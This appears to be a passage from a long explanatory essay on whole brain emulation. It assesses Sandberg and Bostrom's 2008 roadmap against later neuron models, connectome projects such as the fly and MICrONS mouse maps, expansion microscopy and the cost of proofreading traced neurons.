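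Randal Koene, one of the participants, later questioned whether to look for a single level of detail. When Luke Muehlhauser asked him about scale separation in an interview, he answered "yes-ish". He suspected that an emulation would mostly work at one level and go deeper in some places or at some times. He thought the spikes alone might often be enough, and pointed to Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Koene also complained that the 2008 report had neglected system identification, which means treating a piece of tissue as a closed box and working out from its inputs and outputs how it transforms signals. With this method, the modeller decides which signals matter and where to draw the boxes, and these choices determine the level of detail. The method is difficult because it requires recording those signals in living tissue.

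### What a spiking neuron looks like in equations

The membrane of a neuron separates electric charges, which creates a voltage between the inside and the outside of the cell. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, a standard choice at level 4, keeps track of this voltage and nothing else. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, a study of the primate visual system, uses a version of this equation:

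τ dV/dt = V0 − V + RI

V is the voltage, V0 its resting value, I the current from other neurons and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V crosses a threshold, the model records a spike, resets V to a low value and holds it there briefly.

Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a firing threshold of −50 millivolts, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megohms. A steady current of 0.15 nanoamperes pushes the voltage towards −55, so the neuron never fires. Twice that current pushes the voltage towards −40, and it crosses the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the voltage then resets to −70 immediately, the neuron fires about 45 times a second. A computer simulates this neuron in small time steps. If the programmer calculates the constants beforehand, each step takes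 two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with the threshold.

That makes five operations, the same figure that Izhikevich (2004) gave for simulating a millisecond of an integrate-and-fire neuron. Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician who worked on models of neurons, compared eleven of them by how much computation they needed and how many features of real firing they could reproduce. The integrate-and-fire model reproduced three. It cannot produce bursts of spikes, for example, or a threshold that shifts with the neuron's recent history.

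Izhikevich had proposed a model of his own in *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003), with two variables:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, and u stands for the processes that bring it back down after a spike. Above a certain voltage, the squared term makes v rise faster and faster, producing the upstroke of the spike. When v reaches 30, the program resets it to c and adds d to u. The four settings a, b, c and d determine the type of cell. With c at −65 and d at 8, the model behaves like a typical neuron, firing quickly at first and then at a steady rate. With c at −50 and d at 2, the voltage restarts closer to the threshold and the neuron fires in bursts, each ending when u has built up enough to stop it. In Izhikevich's comparison, the model needs 13 operations per millisecond and reproduces 21 features.

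The variable u does not correspond to any single thing in the cell, which is a weakness for emulation. A modeller can choose the four settings so that the model fires like a neuron she has recorded, but she cannot measure those settings by counting the channels in the neuron's membrane.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had started from the membrane itself. In 1952 they published equations for the giant nerve fibre of the squid, based on measurements of the currents through it. Ions, which are charged atoms, cross the membrane through protein pores called ion channels, and the channels open and close as the voltage changes:

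C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g is the largest conductance that the channels can provide, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the gates in the channels are open. Each gate has its own equation, which for m is

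dm/dt = αm(V)(1 − m) − βm(V)m

where αm and βm are the rates of opening and closing at the present voltage. A spike follows from these equations without any rule that tells the neuron to fire. A small rise in voltage opens the m gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. The slower h gates then shut the sodium channels while the n gates open the potassium channels, and potassium flowing out brings the voltage down again. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, calculating one spike on a hand-cranked machine took eight hours of hard manual labour.

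Izhikevich put the cost of this model at 1,200 operations per millisecond, and credited it with 19 features.

| Model | Variables | Operations per simulated millisecond | Firing features reproduced | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 3 | Bursts, changing thresholds, ion channels, the cell's shape |
| Izhikevich (2003) | 2 | 13 | 21 | Ion channels, the cell's shape |
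| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 1,200 | 19 | The cell's shape, most of its channel types, its internal chemistry |

Counting features in this way suits someone who wants a network with realistic-looking activity. A model gets credit for being able to burst, even if it wouldn't burst when a particular neuron did. An emulator needs to get that timing right. Izhikevich's figures also cover only a current into the cell body and exclude the work of simulating dendrites and synapses.

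The computational advantage of Izhikevich's model depends on taking long steps. Musacchio's programming tutorial *Izhikevich model* (2024) recommends steps of 0.1 milliseconds as a good starting point for accuracy. Ten times as many steps would raise the computation from 13 operations per millisecond to about 130, and the advantage over Hodgkin and Huxley's model would fall from about ninetyfold to ninefold. Zanichelli and colleagues noted that high accuracy can push the number of operations into the hundreds or thousands, where the advantage may vanish. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) re-examined three beliefs that had been common since Izhikevich's paper: that Hodgkin and Huxley's model needs too much computation to be usable, that Izhikevich's is as efficient as integrate-and-fire, and that it is more efficient than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Researchers still disagree about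 which model needs the least computation for a given accuracy, because they use different benchmarks and write their programs differently.

### Cutting a neuron into compartments

All three models treat the neuron as a point with a single voltage. Real dendrites branch over hundreds of micrometres, and a signal fades as it travels along them. In a simple cable the voltage at distance x from its source is

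V(x) = V0 exp(−x/λ), with λ = √((d/4) RM/RA)

where V0 is now the voltage at the source, d is the diameter of the dendrite, RM the resistance of its membrane and RA the resistance of the fluid inside. The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to about 37 per cent of its original value. A dendrite four times as thick has a length constant twice as long.

A compartment model divides the cell into pieces short enough to have roughly one voltage each. Modellers commonly make each piece a twentieth to a tenth of the length constant, so that the voltage falls by about 5 to 10 per cent along it. A typical length constant is 2 millimetres, which gives pieces 100 to 200 micrometres long, but they have to be 10 micrometres or less where a dendrite branches often. Each piece gets its own version of Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, with an extra term for the current from each neighbour,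 g(Vneighbour − V), which is proportional to the voltage difference. A model with all of these parts is a full level 5 model. *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025), for example, models a large cortical cell with eight compartments per branch and recalculates their state forty times per millisecond.

Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimated the number of compartments from the number of synapses, which gives up to ten thousand for one neuron. At 1,200 operations per compartment, that neuron would need 12 million operations per millisecond, more than two million times as many as an integrate-and-fire neuron. The amount of computation needed therefore varies enormously across the range of levels the workshop favoured.

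*Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (2026) reports that realistic compartment models often need too much computation for use in networks, and that modellers commonly substitute two-compartment versions, with one compartment for the cell body and one for the dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues reported the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations. If that holds across the brain, most of the extra computation required at level 5 would be unnecessary.

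### The case for finer detail

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether neurons signal mainly by how often they fire or by exactly when. People recognise what they see too quickly for the brain to average spikes over a long period, which suggests that timing matters at least some of the time. Timing also affects learning, so a model with the right average firing rate may still learn the wrong things if its spike timing is wrong. Many synapses grow stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if the order is reversed, and they can register the order with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the evidence incomplete but assumed, to be safe, that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. This requirement does not rule out level 4, since any of the simple models can run with short time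 steps.

The shape of the dendrites is a more direct problem for point-neuron models. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell, and a branch can produce its own local spikes, so parts of a single neuron can act as a small network. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computation within the dendrites might be significant and impossible for any point model to reproduce. If so, an emulation would have to model at least some parts of each neuron separately.

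About 200 chemical species inside the cell help change the strength of synapses. Much of this chemistry may be redundant, with several reactions doing the same job to make the process reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a single weight per synapse would be too simple, but that a handful of variables would account for most of what experimenters observe. They did not know whether a model would also have to track gene activity, which long-term changes in synapses depend on. Gene activity changes over minutes or hours, so a computer could update it far less often than the voltages.

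Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often across a whole region, and they affect mood, learning and perception. By 2008 biologists knew of more than 200, along with about ten major neurotransmitters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many remained undiscovered by looking at receptors, the proteins that detect these chemicals. In 2003 there were 150 to 200 receptors whose matching chemical was unknown, and researchers were finding matches for seven or eight a year. At that rate they would finish in about twenty years and discover some 50 more transmitters. A modeller would also need to know how much each type of neuron responds to each chemical.

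Some signals also travel outside the wiring. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and can spread 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from its source, and simulations suggest that neurons can detect dopamine from a single release up to 20 micrometres away. A connectome does not show which cells these chemicals reach. To include them, a modeller could divide the brain into small cubes and calculate the concentrations in each. A human brain would need about 1.4 × 10^12 cubes 10 micrometres wide, which is fewer than its number of synapses.

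Glia are brain cells that do not fire spikes. They can excite and inhibit nearby neurons, although biologists long thought they only provided support. Waves of calcium also spread through networks of glia. If an emulation had to model this activity in detail, storage needs would rise at least tenfold. Computing needs would rise much less, because calcium in glia changes over seconds rather than milliseconds.

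Finally, the brain's structure changes over time. Dendrites grow and retract over months, and some of the small spines that carry synapses appear or vanish within days, although most last for months. A few regions of the adult brain also produce new neurons, which takes more than a week. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation could probably do without new neurons if it only had to run for a few days. An emulation that had to work for years would probably need at least the changes in its connections, and its makers would have to model where a growing branch goes and what it attaches to.

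### How likely each complication seemed

Sandberg and Bostrom made a table of these and several other possibilities, estimating how likely each was to be necessary and how much trouble it would cause.

| Feature | Likelihood that emulation needs it | Difficulty if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor: some extra tissue to scan |
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor: extra variables and settings |
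| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor: similar to known ones |
| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor: similar to known ones |
| Diffusion of signalling chemicals | Somewhat likely | Medium: needs models of diffusion and fine geometry |
| Body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Medium: needs data on metabolism |
| New neurons and connections | Somewhat likely | Medium: needs models of growth |
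| Glia | Possible | Minor: more compartments, but slower ones |
| Electric fields between neurons | Possible | Medium: needs a fine-grained simulation of the fields |
| Activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound: most scanning methods would fail |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound: needs new scanning methods and quantum computers |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound: needs analog hardware |
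| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

These ratings are informal judgements. Sandberg and Bostrom attached no probabilities to the words they used and did not describe how they chose them. Koene told Muehlhauser that he agreed with most of the ratings, but he had attended the workshop, so his agreement adds little independent support.

The entry about activity has better evidence than most. A scan of preserved tissue would lose whatever the brain held only as a pattern of firing, such as a telephone number someone was about to dial. But people have recovered after cold-water accidents in which their brain activity stopped for a time, which suggests that memories and personality survive in the brain's structure. The copy would probably forget only the period shortly before the scan.

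The table's rating of unknown neuromodulators as a minor problem is harder to accept. A program can easily hold another variable, but elsewhere in the report Sandberg and Bostrom called modelling all these interactions "a sizeable challenge", and progress since then supports that description more than the rating. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that most brain models still left out neuromodulation, and that sensors could observe only a small fraction of these chemicals in living brains.

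### How far simple neurons get

Models built from point neurons explain more than the argument from dendrites might suggest. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) treats most cells in the retina as points and still accounts for most of the phenomena that interest researchers. One of these is direction selectivity, in which a cell responds much more to movement in one direction than in the other. An asymmetrical circuit of point neurons explains this effect, much as its discoverers proposed sixty years ago, even though there is evidence that these cells' dendrites produce their own spikes, which had made a detailed model seem necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested the retina as a promising early test because it is accessible and comparatively well understood. Explaining the retina's main effects is easier than copying one animal's retina, where local signals in the dendrites might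 still change individual responses.

The most informative test in the cortex so far is a model of about 67,000 neurons from the part of the mouse brain that first processes vision. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) used integrate-and-fire neurons with an added current after each spike. They fitted these to recordings from individual mouse cells and kept the 201 fits that explained at least 70 per cent of the variance in a test. They connected copies of these neurons according to statistics from electron microscopy and measurements of synapses, then adjusted the synapse strengths through training until the network's activity resembled recordings from live mice.

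Before training, the network's firing rates had a median similarity to the recordings of 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training raised this to 0.80 when the simulated mouse saw a grey screen and 0.70 when it saw moving stripes. The training included no photographs, but the similarity for photographs also rose, from 0.24 to 0.65. This is good evidence that level 4 can capture the typical activity of a piece of cortex, including its response to unfamiliar input.

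The study by Ito and colleagues is weaker evidence that level 4 can copy an individual. It compared distributions of firing rates across cell types, so a network could score well without any of its neurons matching a specific neuron in a specific mouse. Training could also hide faults in the neuron model, because stronger or weaker synapses can compensate for a cell that responds too little or too much. An emulation would have to work with the synapses its subject actually had. When Ito and colleagues removed the requirement that synaptic strengths follow the measured distributions, the network matched the recorded activity about as well as before, but the pattern of strong and weak connections changed. A network can therefore reproduce a brain's activity without reproducing its inner workings, and an emulation would need to reproduce both.

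A result from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, suggests that a working copy would need finer detail. In *BrainFuse* (2026), a network of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons fitted the activity of a circuit for sensing and movement with less error than a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. But Koene had warned that this worm is a poor guide to mammals, because its neurons communicate mostly without spikes. This puts a model built around a firing threshold at a disadvantage. Both networks also used generic layers between the sensory neurons and the neurons that command movement, so the comparison does not test a copy of the worm's wiring.

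In 2025, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues still called the question of which biological details are necessary "central" and "unresolved". In a web summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they counted a model as an emulation only if it included at least point neurons, several cell types and the timescale of spikes. They proposed measuring the wiring, molecules and activity of the same animal, in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, to find out which of these a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom described a similar test in 2008. It has been slow to arrive because data on both the structure and the activity of one individual are exceptionally rare, and even where they exist, the wiring diagram often lacks the molecular detail that finer models require.

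## Scanning a brain finely enough

Most people at the workshop thought a copy would need individual neurons and synapses, so the scan would have to show which neuron connects to which. The thinnest axons and the narrowest parts of the spines that carry many synapses are about 50 nanometres across. Losing track of one of these fibres means losing every synapse farther along it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore asked for a resolution of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions, which puts ten pixels across the thinnest fibre. In the third direction they accepted 50 nanometres, a typical thickness for the slices that microscopists were cutting.

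Ordinary light microscopes fall far short of the resolution needed. The wavelength of light limits them to details of about 200 nanometres, so thin axons lying side by side blur together. Electron microscopes can separate the axons, but they cover very little tissue at a time.

A voxel, or three-dimensional picture element, of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres has a volume of 1.4 × 10^24 cubic nanometres, so the number of voxels is

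1.4 × 10^24 / 1,250 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21

Sandberg and Bostrom give this figure in one place and 1.4 × 10^21 in another. The larger number implies a brain of 1.75 litres, so it looks like an error, and they don't use it in their time estimates. Merkle had reached a similar total in 1989 because his 10-nanometre cubes had nearly the same volume. At one byte per voxel, the images would fill about a billion one-terabyte disks. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested analysing the images as they came in and deleting each batch once software had extracted the neurons from it.

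### How the machines worked

Brain tissue is soft, wet and nearly transparent to an electron beam, so it needs days of preparation. Denk and Horstmann described the steps for rodent brains in *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure* (2004). They pumped a fixative through the animal's blood vessels to preserve the cells' structure, then removed the brain and cut out pieces about 1.5 millimetres in size. They soaked these in compounds of osmium and uranium, heavy metals that stain the cells' membranes. They then replaced the water with alcohol and the alcohol with liquid resin, and baked the pieces for two days to harden the resin.

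A human brain is about a hundred times as wide as those pieces. The chemicals would have to reach all of it evenly, since a diamond knife cuts smoothly only if the resin is equally hard throughout.

Denk and Horstmann put the cutting machine inside the microscope. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across the top of the block and measures how many electrons bounce back. Heavy atoms send back more, so the stained membranes stand out. A diamond knife then shaves off the top 50 to 70 nanometres, and the microscope records the fresh surface. The block returns to the same position each time, so successive images line up to within roughly 10 nanometres. Nobody has to handle the slices, which pile up on the knife as waste.

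The images showed synapses, and even the vesicles in which synapses store their transmitters, and were good enough to follow the thinnest axons. Resolution was weakest in depth, because slices much thinner than 50 nanometres came out uneven and the beam also picked up material from below the surface, although a lower beam energy reduced this second problem. Nobody could go back to a slice for a closer look. One stack of 2,000 images covered a piece of cortex about 55 by 47 by 110 micrometres, far smaller than the reach of a single neuron's branches.

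Scanning time depended heavily on the image quality required. Denk and Horstmann calculated that scanning a cube 0.2 millimetres on a side at 10 × 10 × 50 nanometres, with a very clean signal, would take about ten months. They thought that, with the right stain, 20 nanometres and a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio would probably be enough to trace axons. That would cut the number of voxels to a quarter and the time per voxel to a hundredth, so the scan would take less than a day. The workshop's choice of 5 nanometres was therefore cautious and would make scanning much slower.

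Kenneth Hayworth's machine, a prototype lathe built at Harvard, kept the slices. A block of tissue up to 2 millimetres wide, 10 long and half a millimetre deep turned on a steel axle while a diamond knife cut off one slice per revolution. Each slice floated onto water and then stuck to a moving plastic tape. Previously, a technician had to scoop up such slices with an eyelash. The lathe could cut slices thinner than 40 nanometres, and a microscope could then image them in as much detail as the workshop asked for, down to single vesicles. Technicians could also stain the slices again on the tape, which strengthened the signal and allowed faster imaging.

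Bruce McCormick's knife-edge scanning microscope, from Texas A&M University, shone light through a diamond knife, and a microscope moving with the knife recorded each strip of tissue as it came off the block. The machine recorded up to 200 million pixels a second, enough to cover a mouse brain in about a hundred hours. But each pixel was 0.3 micrometres wide, six times the width of the thinnest axon, so the machine could trace blood vessels and individual stained cells but could not show how densely packed neurons connect. It also needed a stain that worked throughout a large block of tissue, and few existed.

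Some other laboratories removed the surface of the block with an ion beam instead of a knife. Others collected slices by hand and sent electrons through them in a transmission electron microscope. Biologists had used such slices to map the nervous system of *C. elegans* by 1986.

| Method | Finest detail by 2008 | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife-edge light microscope | 300 nm across, 500 nm deep | Blood vessels, stained cells | Too coarse for synapses and thin axons |
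| Block-face electron microscope | 1–20 nm across, 50–70 nm deep | Thin axons, synapses | Slow, and destroys each slice |
| Ion beam in place of the knife | 5 nm across, 30–50 nm deep | The same, more clearly | Blocks only about 0.1 mm wide |
| Hand-collected slices | Under 1 nm across, about 50 nm deep | Axons, synapses, vesicles | A person has to pick up every slice |
| Tape-collecting lathe | 5 nm across, 40 nm deep | Axons, synapses, vesicles | Largest run so far was 400 slices |

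Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that McCormick's microscope or Hayworth's lathe should make a detailed connectome of the brain possible "in the very near future". The claim about McCormick's microscope contradicts their own resolution requirement. The case for the lathe was better, though they credited some of their text on these methods to Hayworth.

### Ten cubic millimetres of visual cortex

To compare the machines, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined a trial project. Some cells in the visual cortex respond mainly to edges at a particular angle, and neuroscientists still disagreed about the wiring that causes this. To settle the question, a laboratory might trace parts of more than a hundred neurons and thousands of synapses, scattered through about 10 cubic millimetres of tissue.

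That volume contains 8 × 10^15 voxels. A block-face microscope recorded about 100,000 a second, so it would need roughly 2,500 years (Sandberg and Bostrom rounded this to 2,000). It would also have to image everything at full resolution, because the neurons of interest could be anywhere and the knife would destroy whatever the microscope missed. Slices from the lathe could be imaged at about a million voxels a second, which would still take 250 years.

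But slices stored on tape can be imaged later, and only where needed. The lathe would need about three months to cut the block. A researcher could then image all the slices coarsely in a few days, find a neuron of interest, and take high-resolution images only where its branches ran. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that these images would cover perhaps a thousandth of the volume, which would cut the high-resolution imaging time from 250 years to three months.

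The estimate assumed that the lathe could cut about 32,000 slices in a row without a serious failure, though its largest run so far was 400. It also left out the long fibres that bring signals to the cortex from deeper in the brain, assuming that much coarser images would be enough to trace them. A person or program would also have to follow each branch quickly enough to direct the microscope to the next area. Imaging for a few days at a million voxels a second gives pixels about a micrometre wide, which show cell bodies but not thin axons, so the coarse images could not provide much of this guidance.

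The saving also depends on mapping only a few neurons, whereas an emulation needs every neuron in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that mapping 100,000 neurons in a human brain would require imaging only about 0.01 per cent of it.

### The whole human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assumed a much smaller saving for a complete scan. They supposed that a tenth of the brain would need full resolution and that coarser images would do for cell body interiors and the thick fibre bundles in the white matter. That leaves 1.1 × 10^20 voxels.

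Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed a much faster microscope. Chipmakers were developing machines with hundreds or thousands of electron beams to draw finer circuits, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought these would be easy to adapt. They expected a microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels a second, to be feasible in ten years. A thousand such microscopes would record 10^12 voxels a second and finish scanning the brain in 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years. Cutting the brain would take another three and a half years on a thousand lathes, if each worked ten times as fast as the prototype.

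The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each microscope had a hundred beams, or if the whole brain needed full resolution, imaging would take 35 years. The estimate also allows no time for breakdowns. At 10 cubic millimetres per block, technicians would have to divide the brain into about 140,000 blocks, prepare every one well, and lose almost nothing at the edges. Sandberg and Bostrom called the slicing alone "an enormous feat" and offered the imaging figure "very tentatively".

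### From the fly to a cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest complete brain mapped at this resolution is a fruit fly's. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reported 139,255 neurons in an adult female, with 54.5 million synapses between them. Software detected about 130 million synapses in all, in 0.0175 cubic millimetres of neuropil, the tissue where the fibres meet. That is 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, compared with less than one in mammalian cortex, so a fly's brain is hard to map despite its small size. The project used images that Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018) had published in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*. The set contained 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

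The fly's brain, including its cell bodies, has a volume of about 0.04 cubic millimetres, or 3 × 10^13 voxels at the workshop's resolution. A single microscope recording a million voxels a second could image it in a year, so microscopes were nearly fast enough for a fly in 2008. The finished map came six years after the images because tracing the neurons and correcting the traces took so long.

A second map, Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the total as 166,000 neurons.

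For mammals, the best test of the workshop's expectations is a block of mouse visual cortex of about 0.93 cubic millimetres (1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm). In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe how the MICrONS project cut it into 27,972 slices in 12 days. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it before it lost several slices in a row. Five microscopes then took about six months to image the slices at 4 nanometres, producing 2 petabytes of data. The block contains more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons by Zanichelli and colleagues' count, and software found 524 million synapses.

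Slicing was more reliable than it had been with the prototype lathe. In the part of the block that Bae and colleagues analysed, they lost about one slice in a thousand and never two in a row. But partway through they had to change the knife and trim the block again, which split the data into two parts that they had to reconstruct separately. A human brain would require thousands of times as many interruptions.

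The speeds were well below what the human estimate required. The table's figures for the mouse project are averages calculated from its volume, resolution and running time.

| | Reached by 2008 | Assumed for a human brain | Mouse cortex (MICrONS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue sliced per machine per day | 0.1 mm³ | 1 mm³ | 0.08 mm³ |
| Voxels per second per microscope | 1 million | 1,000 million | About 20 million |
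| Share of the tissue imaged at full resolution | Not applicable | A tenth | Nearly all |

Bae and colleagues cut slices no faster than Hayworth's prototype did. Their imaging was about twenty times faster than in 2008, but fifty times slower than the thousand-beam microscope was supposed to be. At these rates, a thousand slicing machines would need nearly 50 years to slice a human brain, and a thousand microscopes would need about 170 years to image a tenth of it. The team was trying not to lose slices, and might have cut faster if it had aimed for speed. Still, nothing in the project suggests that the thousandfold gain in imaging speed was close.

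The trial project in the visual cortex looks more feasible in hindsight. Five of the mouse project's microscopes could image all 10 cubic millimetres, rather than selected parts, at the workshop's resolution in about two and a half years. Nobody had done this by 2025, when the largest densely mapped volumes from mice and humans were about one cubic millimetre each, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. One cubic millimetre is 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought the trial potentially feasible "in the near-term", so they were too optimistic by at least a decade.

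Sandberg and Bostrom were right that collecting slices on tape would allow larger volumes, but they expected scanning microscopes to do the imaging. The female fly and mouse projects both used transmission microscopes, which Sandberg and Bostrom had ruled out for 10 cubic millimetres because people had to collect the slices by hand. They suggested solving this with a tape that had slots for the electrons to pass through, and the mouse project used such a tape. They also noted that transmission microscopes might eventually become much faster because their cameras record many pixels at once.

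The workshop's resolution requirement has held up well and was, if anything, on the strict side. Bae and colleagues imaged at 4 nanometres but traced the neurons from aligned images reduced to 8 nanometres to save space. At 8 × 8 × 40 nanometres, a human brain has about 5.5 × 10^20 voxels, half the workshop's number.

### Enlarging the brain instead

In 2008, light microscopes were fast but could not resolve thin axons. Biologists have since got round this by enlarging the tissue. In expansion microscopy, they infuse it with a polymer that swells and moves the cells' structures apart. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports expansion to twenty times the original size. At that scale, an axon 50 nanometres wide becomes a micrometre wide, and a light microscope that can resolve 200 nanometres can resolve 10 nanometres in the original tissue. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation,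 has added protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, so that software can tell neighbouring fibres apart. Sandberg and Bostrom listed several ways to improve the resolution of light microscopes but did not anticipate expanding the tissue.

Tissue that grows twentyfold in each direction takes up 8,000 times the space, so a mouse brain would expand to about three and a half litres and a human brain to about 11 cubic metres. Technicians would have to cut up and image all of the expanded tissue, although they could use much cheaper microscopes.

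Schons estimates that expansion, barcodes and better tracing software could together map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. By comparison, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected the imaging alone to occupy 20 electron microscopes for five years and cost $200–300 million. To produce the projected 500 petabytes of images, each microscope would have to record about 160 million bytes a second. At one byte per voxel, that is eight times the mouse cortex project's rate, but only a sixth of what Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped for by about 2018. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by either method, and Schons, who also worked on Zanichelli's report, advocates for the field.

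At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, the researcher David Dalrymple also supported expansion. He argued that electron microscopy with membrane stains would not work for emulation, but that expanded tissue with fluorescent labels might. In a talk on uploading a human brain within five years, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome proposed that scanning every synapse could take less than a year and cost under $100 million. That is hard to believe, since it is no more than Schons's estimate for a mouse, and a human brain has about three thousand times the volume.

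## Turning brain images into a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom gave nine pages of their report to interpretation, the step between the scan and the simulation. At the workshop's resolution, a cube of cortex 10 micrometres wide, barely large enough to hold one cell body, becomes 200 images of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Most of the cube is a tangle of passing fibres, and it contains about 560 synapses if it is as dense as the mouse cortex that the MICrONS project mapped.

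### From slices to neurons

Software first aligns the slices. It shifts, rotates and scales each image to match the previous one as closely as possible, then corrects for uneven stretching. Where a slice is missing, it estimates the contents from the slices on either side. Gaps between separately cut pieces are a bigger problem. McCormick's microscope damaged up to 5 micrometres of tissue between neighbouring columns. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested filling large gaps with generic neurons and connections, generated from statistics on intact tissue. This might keep the network working, but the filled parts would not be copies of the original brain.

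The next step is to trace each fibre from slice to slice. Membranes outline the fibres, and the program has to match each outline to the same fibre's outline in the next slice. Many programs of the period searched for cylinders, so they handled smooth stretches of dendrite but did badly where spines stuck out. Tracing software still makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins pieces of different neurons, so that one cell is given another's synapses.

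In 2008 people did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. The cube would have taken one person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10^15 cubic micrometres, so the whole job would have taken

1.4 × 10^15 × (1 to 2 hours) = 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^15 hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly a trillion working years, which would take eight billion people working full-time between 90 and 175 years.

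Software now does most of the tracing, and people proofread it by correcting its mistakes. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. At those rates, one person would need 23 to 35 working years for the female fly's 139,255 neurons and 1.4 million for a mouse's 70 million. In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, people had fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons by the time Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

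The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a mouse brain shows the same imbalance. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. That is $100 to $300 per neuron for proofreading, which may be optimistic, since Schons gives a current price of about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. At that price, proofreading would cost $70 billion.

Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that includes a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores whether the result looks like a real neuron. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, to a rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, the small cube would take less than a minute. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90–260 million, about as much as the imaging.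 A human brain would still take 21 billion hours, or ten million working years if each hour needs one person's attention. Schons expects software to take over nearly all of this work within years, but still estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought image interpretation might delay early emulations, but they thought faster computers would probably remove the problem. They were right that software could learn to trace neurons. They said less about the labour of correcting its errors, which became the largest cost.

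### What a micrograph leaves out

Once the software has traced the fibres in the cube, it looks for synapses. A synapse appears in an electron micrograph as a cluster of vesicles on the sending side and dark material along the membranes where the two cells meet. Sandberg and Bostrom expected someone to build a reliable detector, and the fly and mouse projects have since used software to find hundreds of millions of synapses.

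If the layer of dark material on the receiving side is thick, the synapse is usually excitatory, and if it is thin, the synapse is usually inhibitory. Between 75 and 95 per cent of synapses in the cortex have the thick layer. The size and contents of the vesicles narrow down the transmitter a little further, but many transmitters come in vesicles that look the same.

Sorting the neurons into types is less certain. Neuroscientists had named about thirty types, though there might be as many as 10,000. The five types in the cortex of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, are easy to tell apart by shape. Some studies of the large pyramidal cells deep in the cerebral cortex found that shape was correlated with firing pattern, while others found no link.

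The model then needs numerical values for the properties of each neuron. Markram's database of cortical neurons had 420 entries for a cell: 234 describing its shape, 135 its electrical responses and 51 its gene activity. A micrograph can directly supply only the entries on shape. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating the rest from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpretation, and said researchers had to address it before anyone could judge whether emulation was viable.

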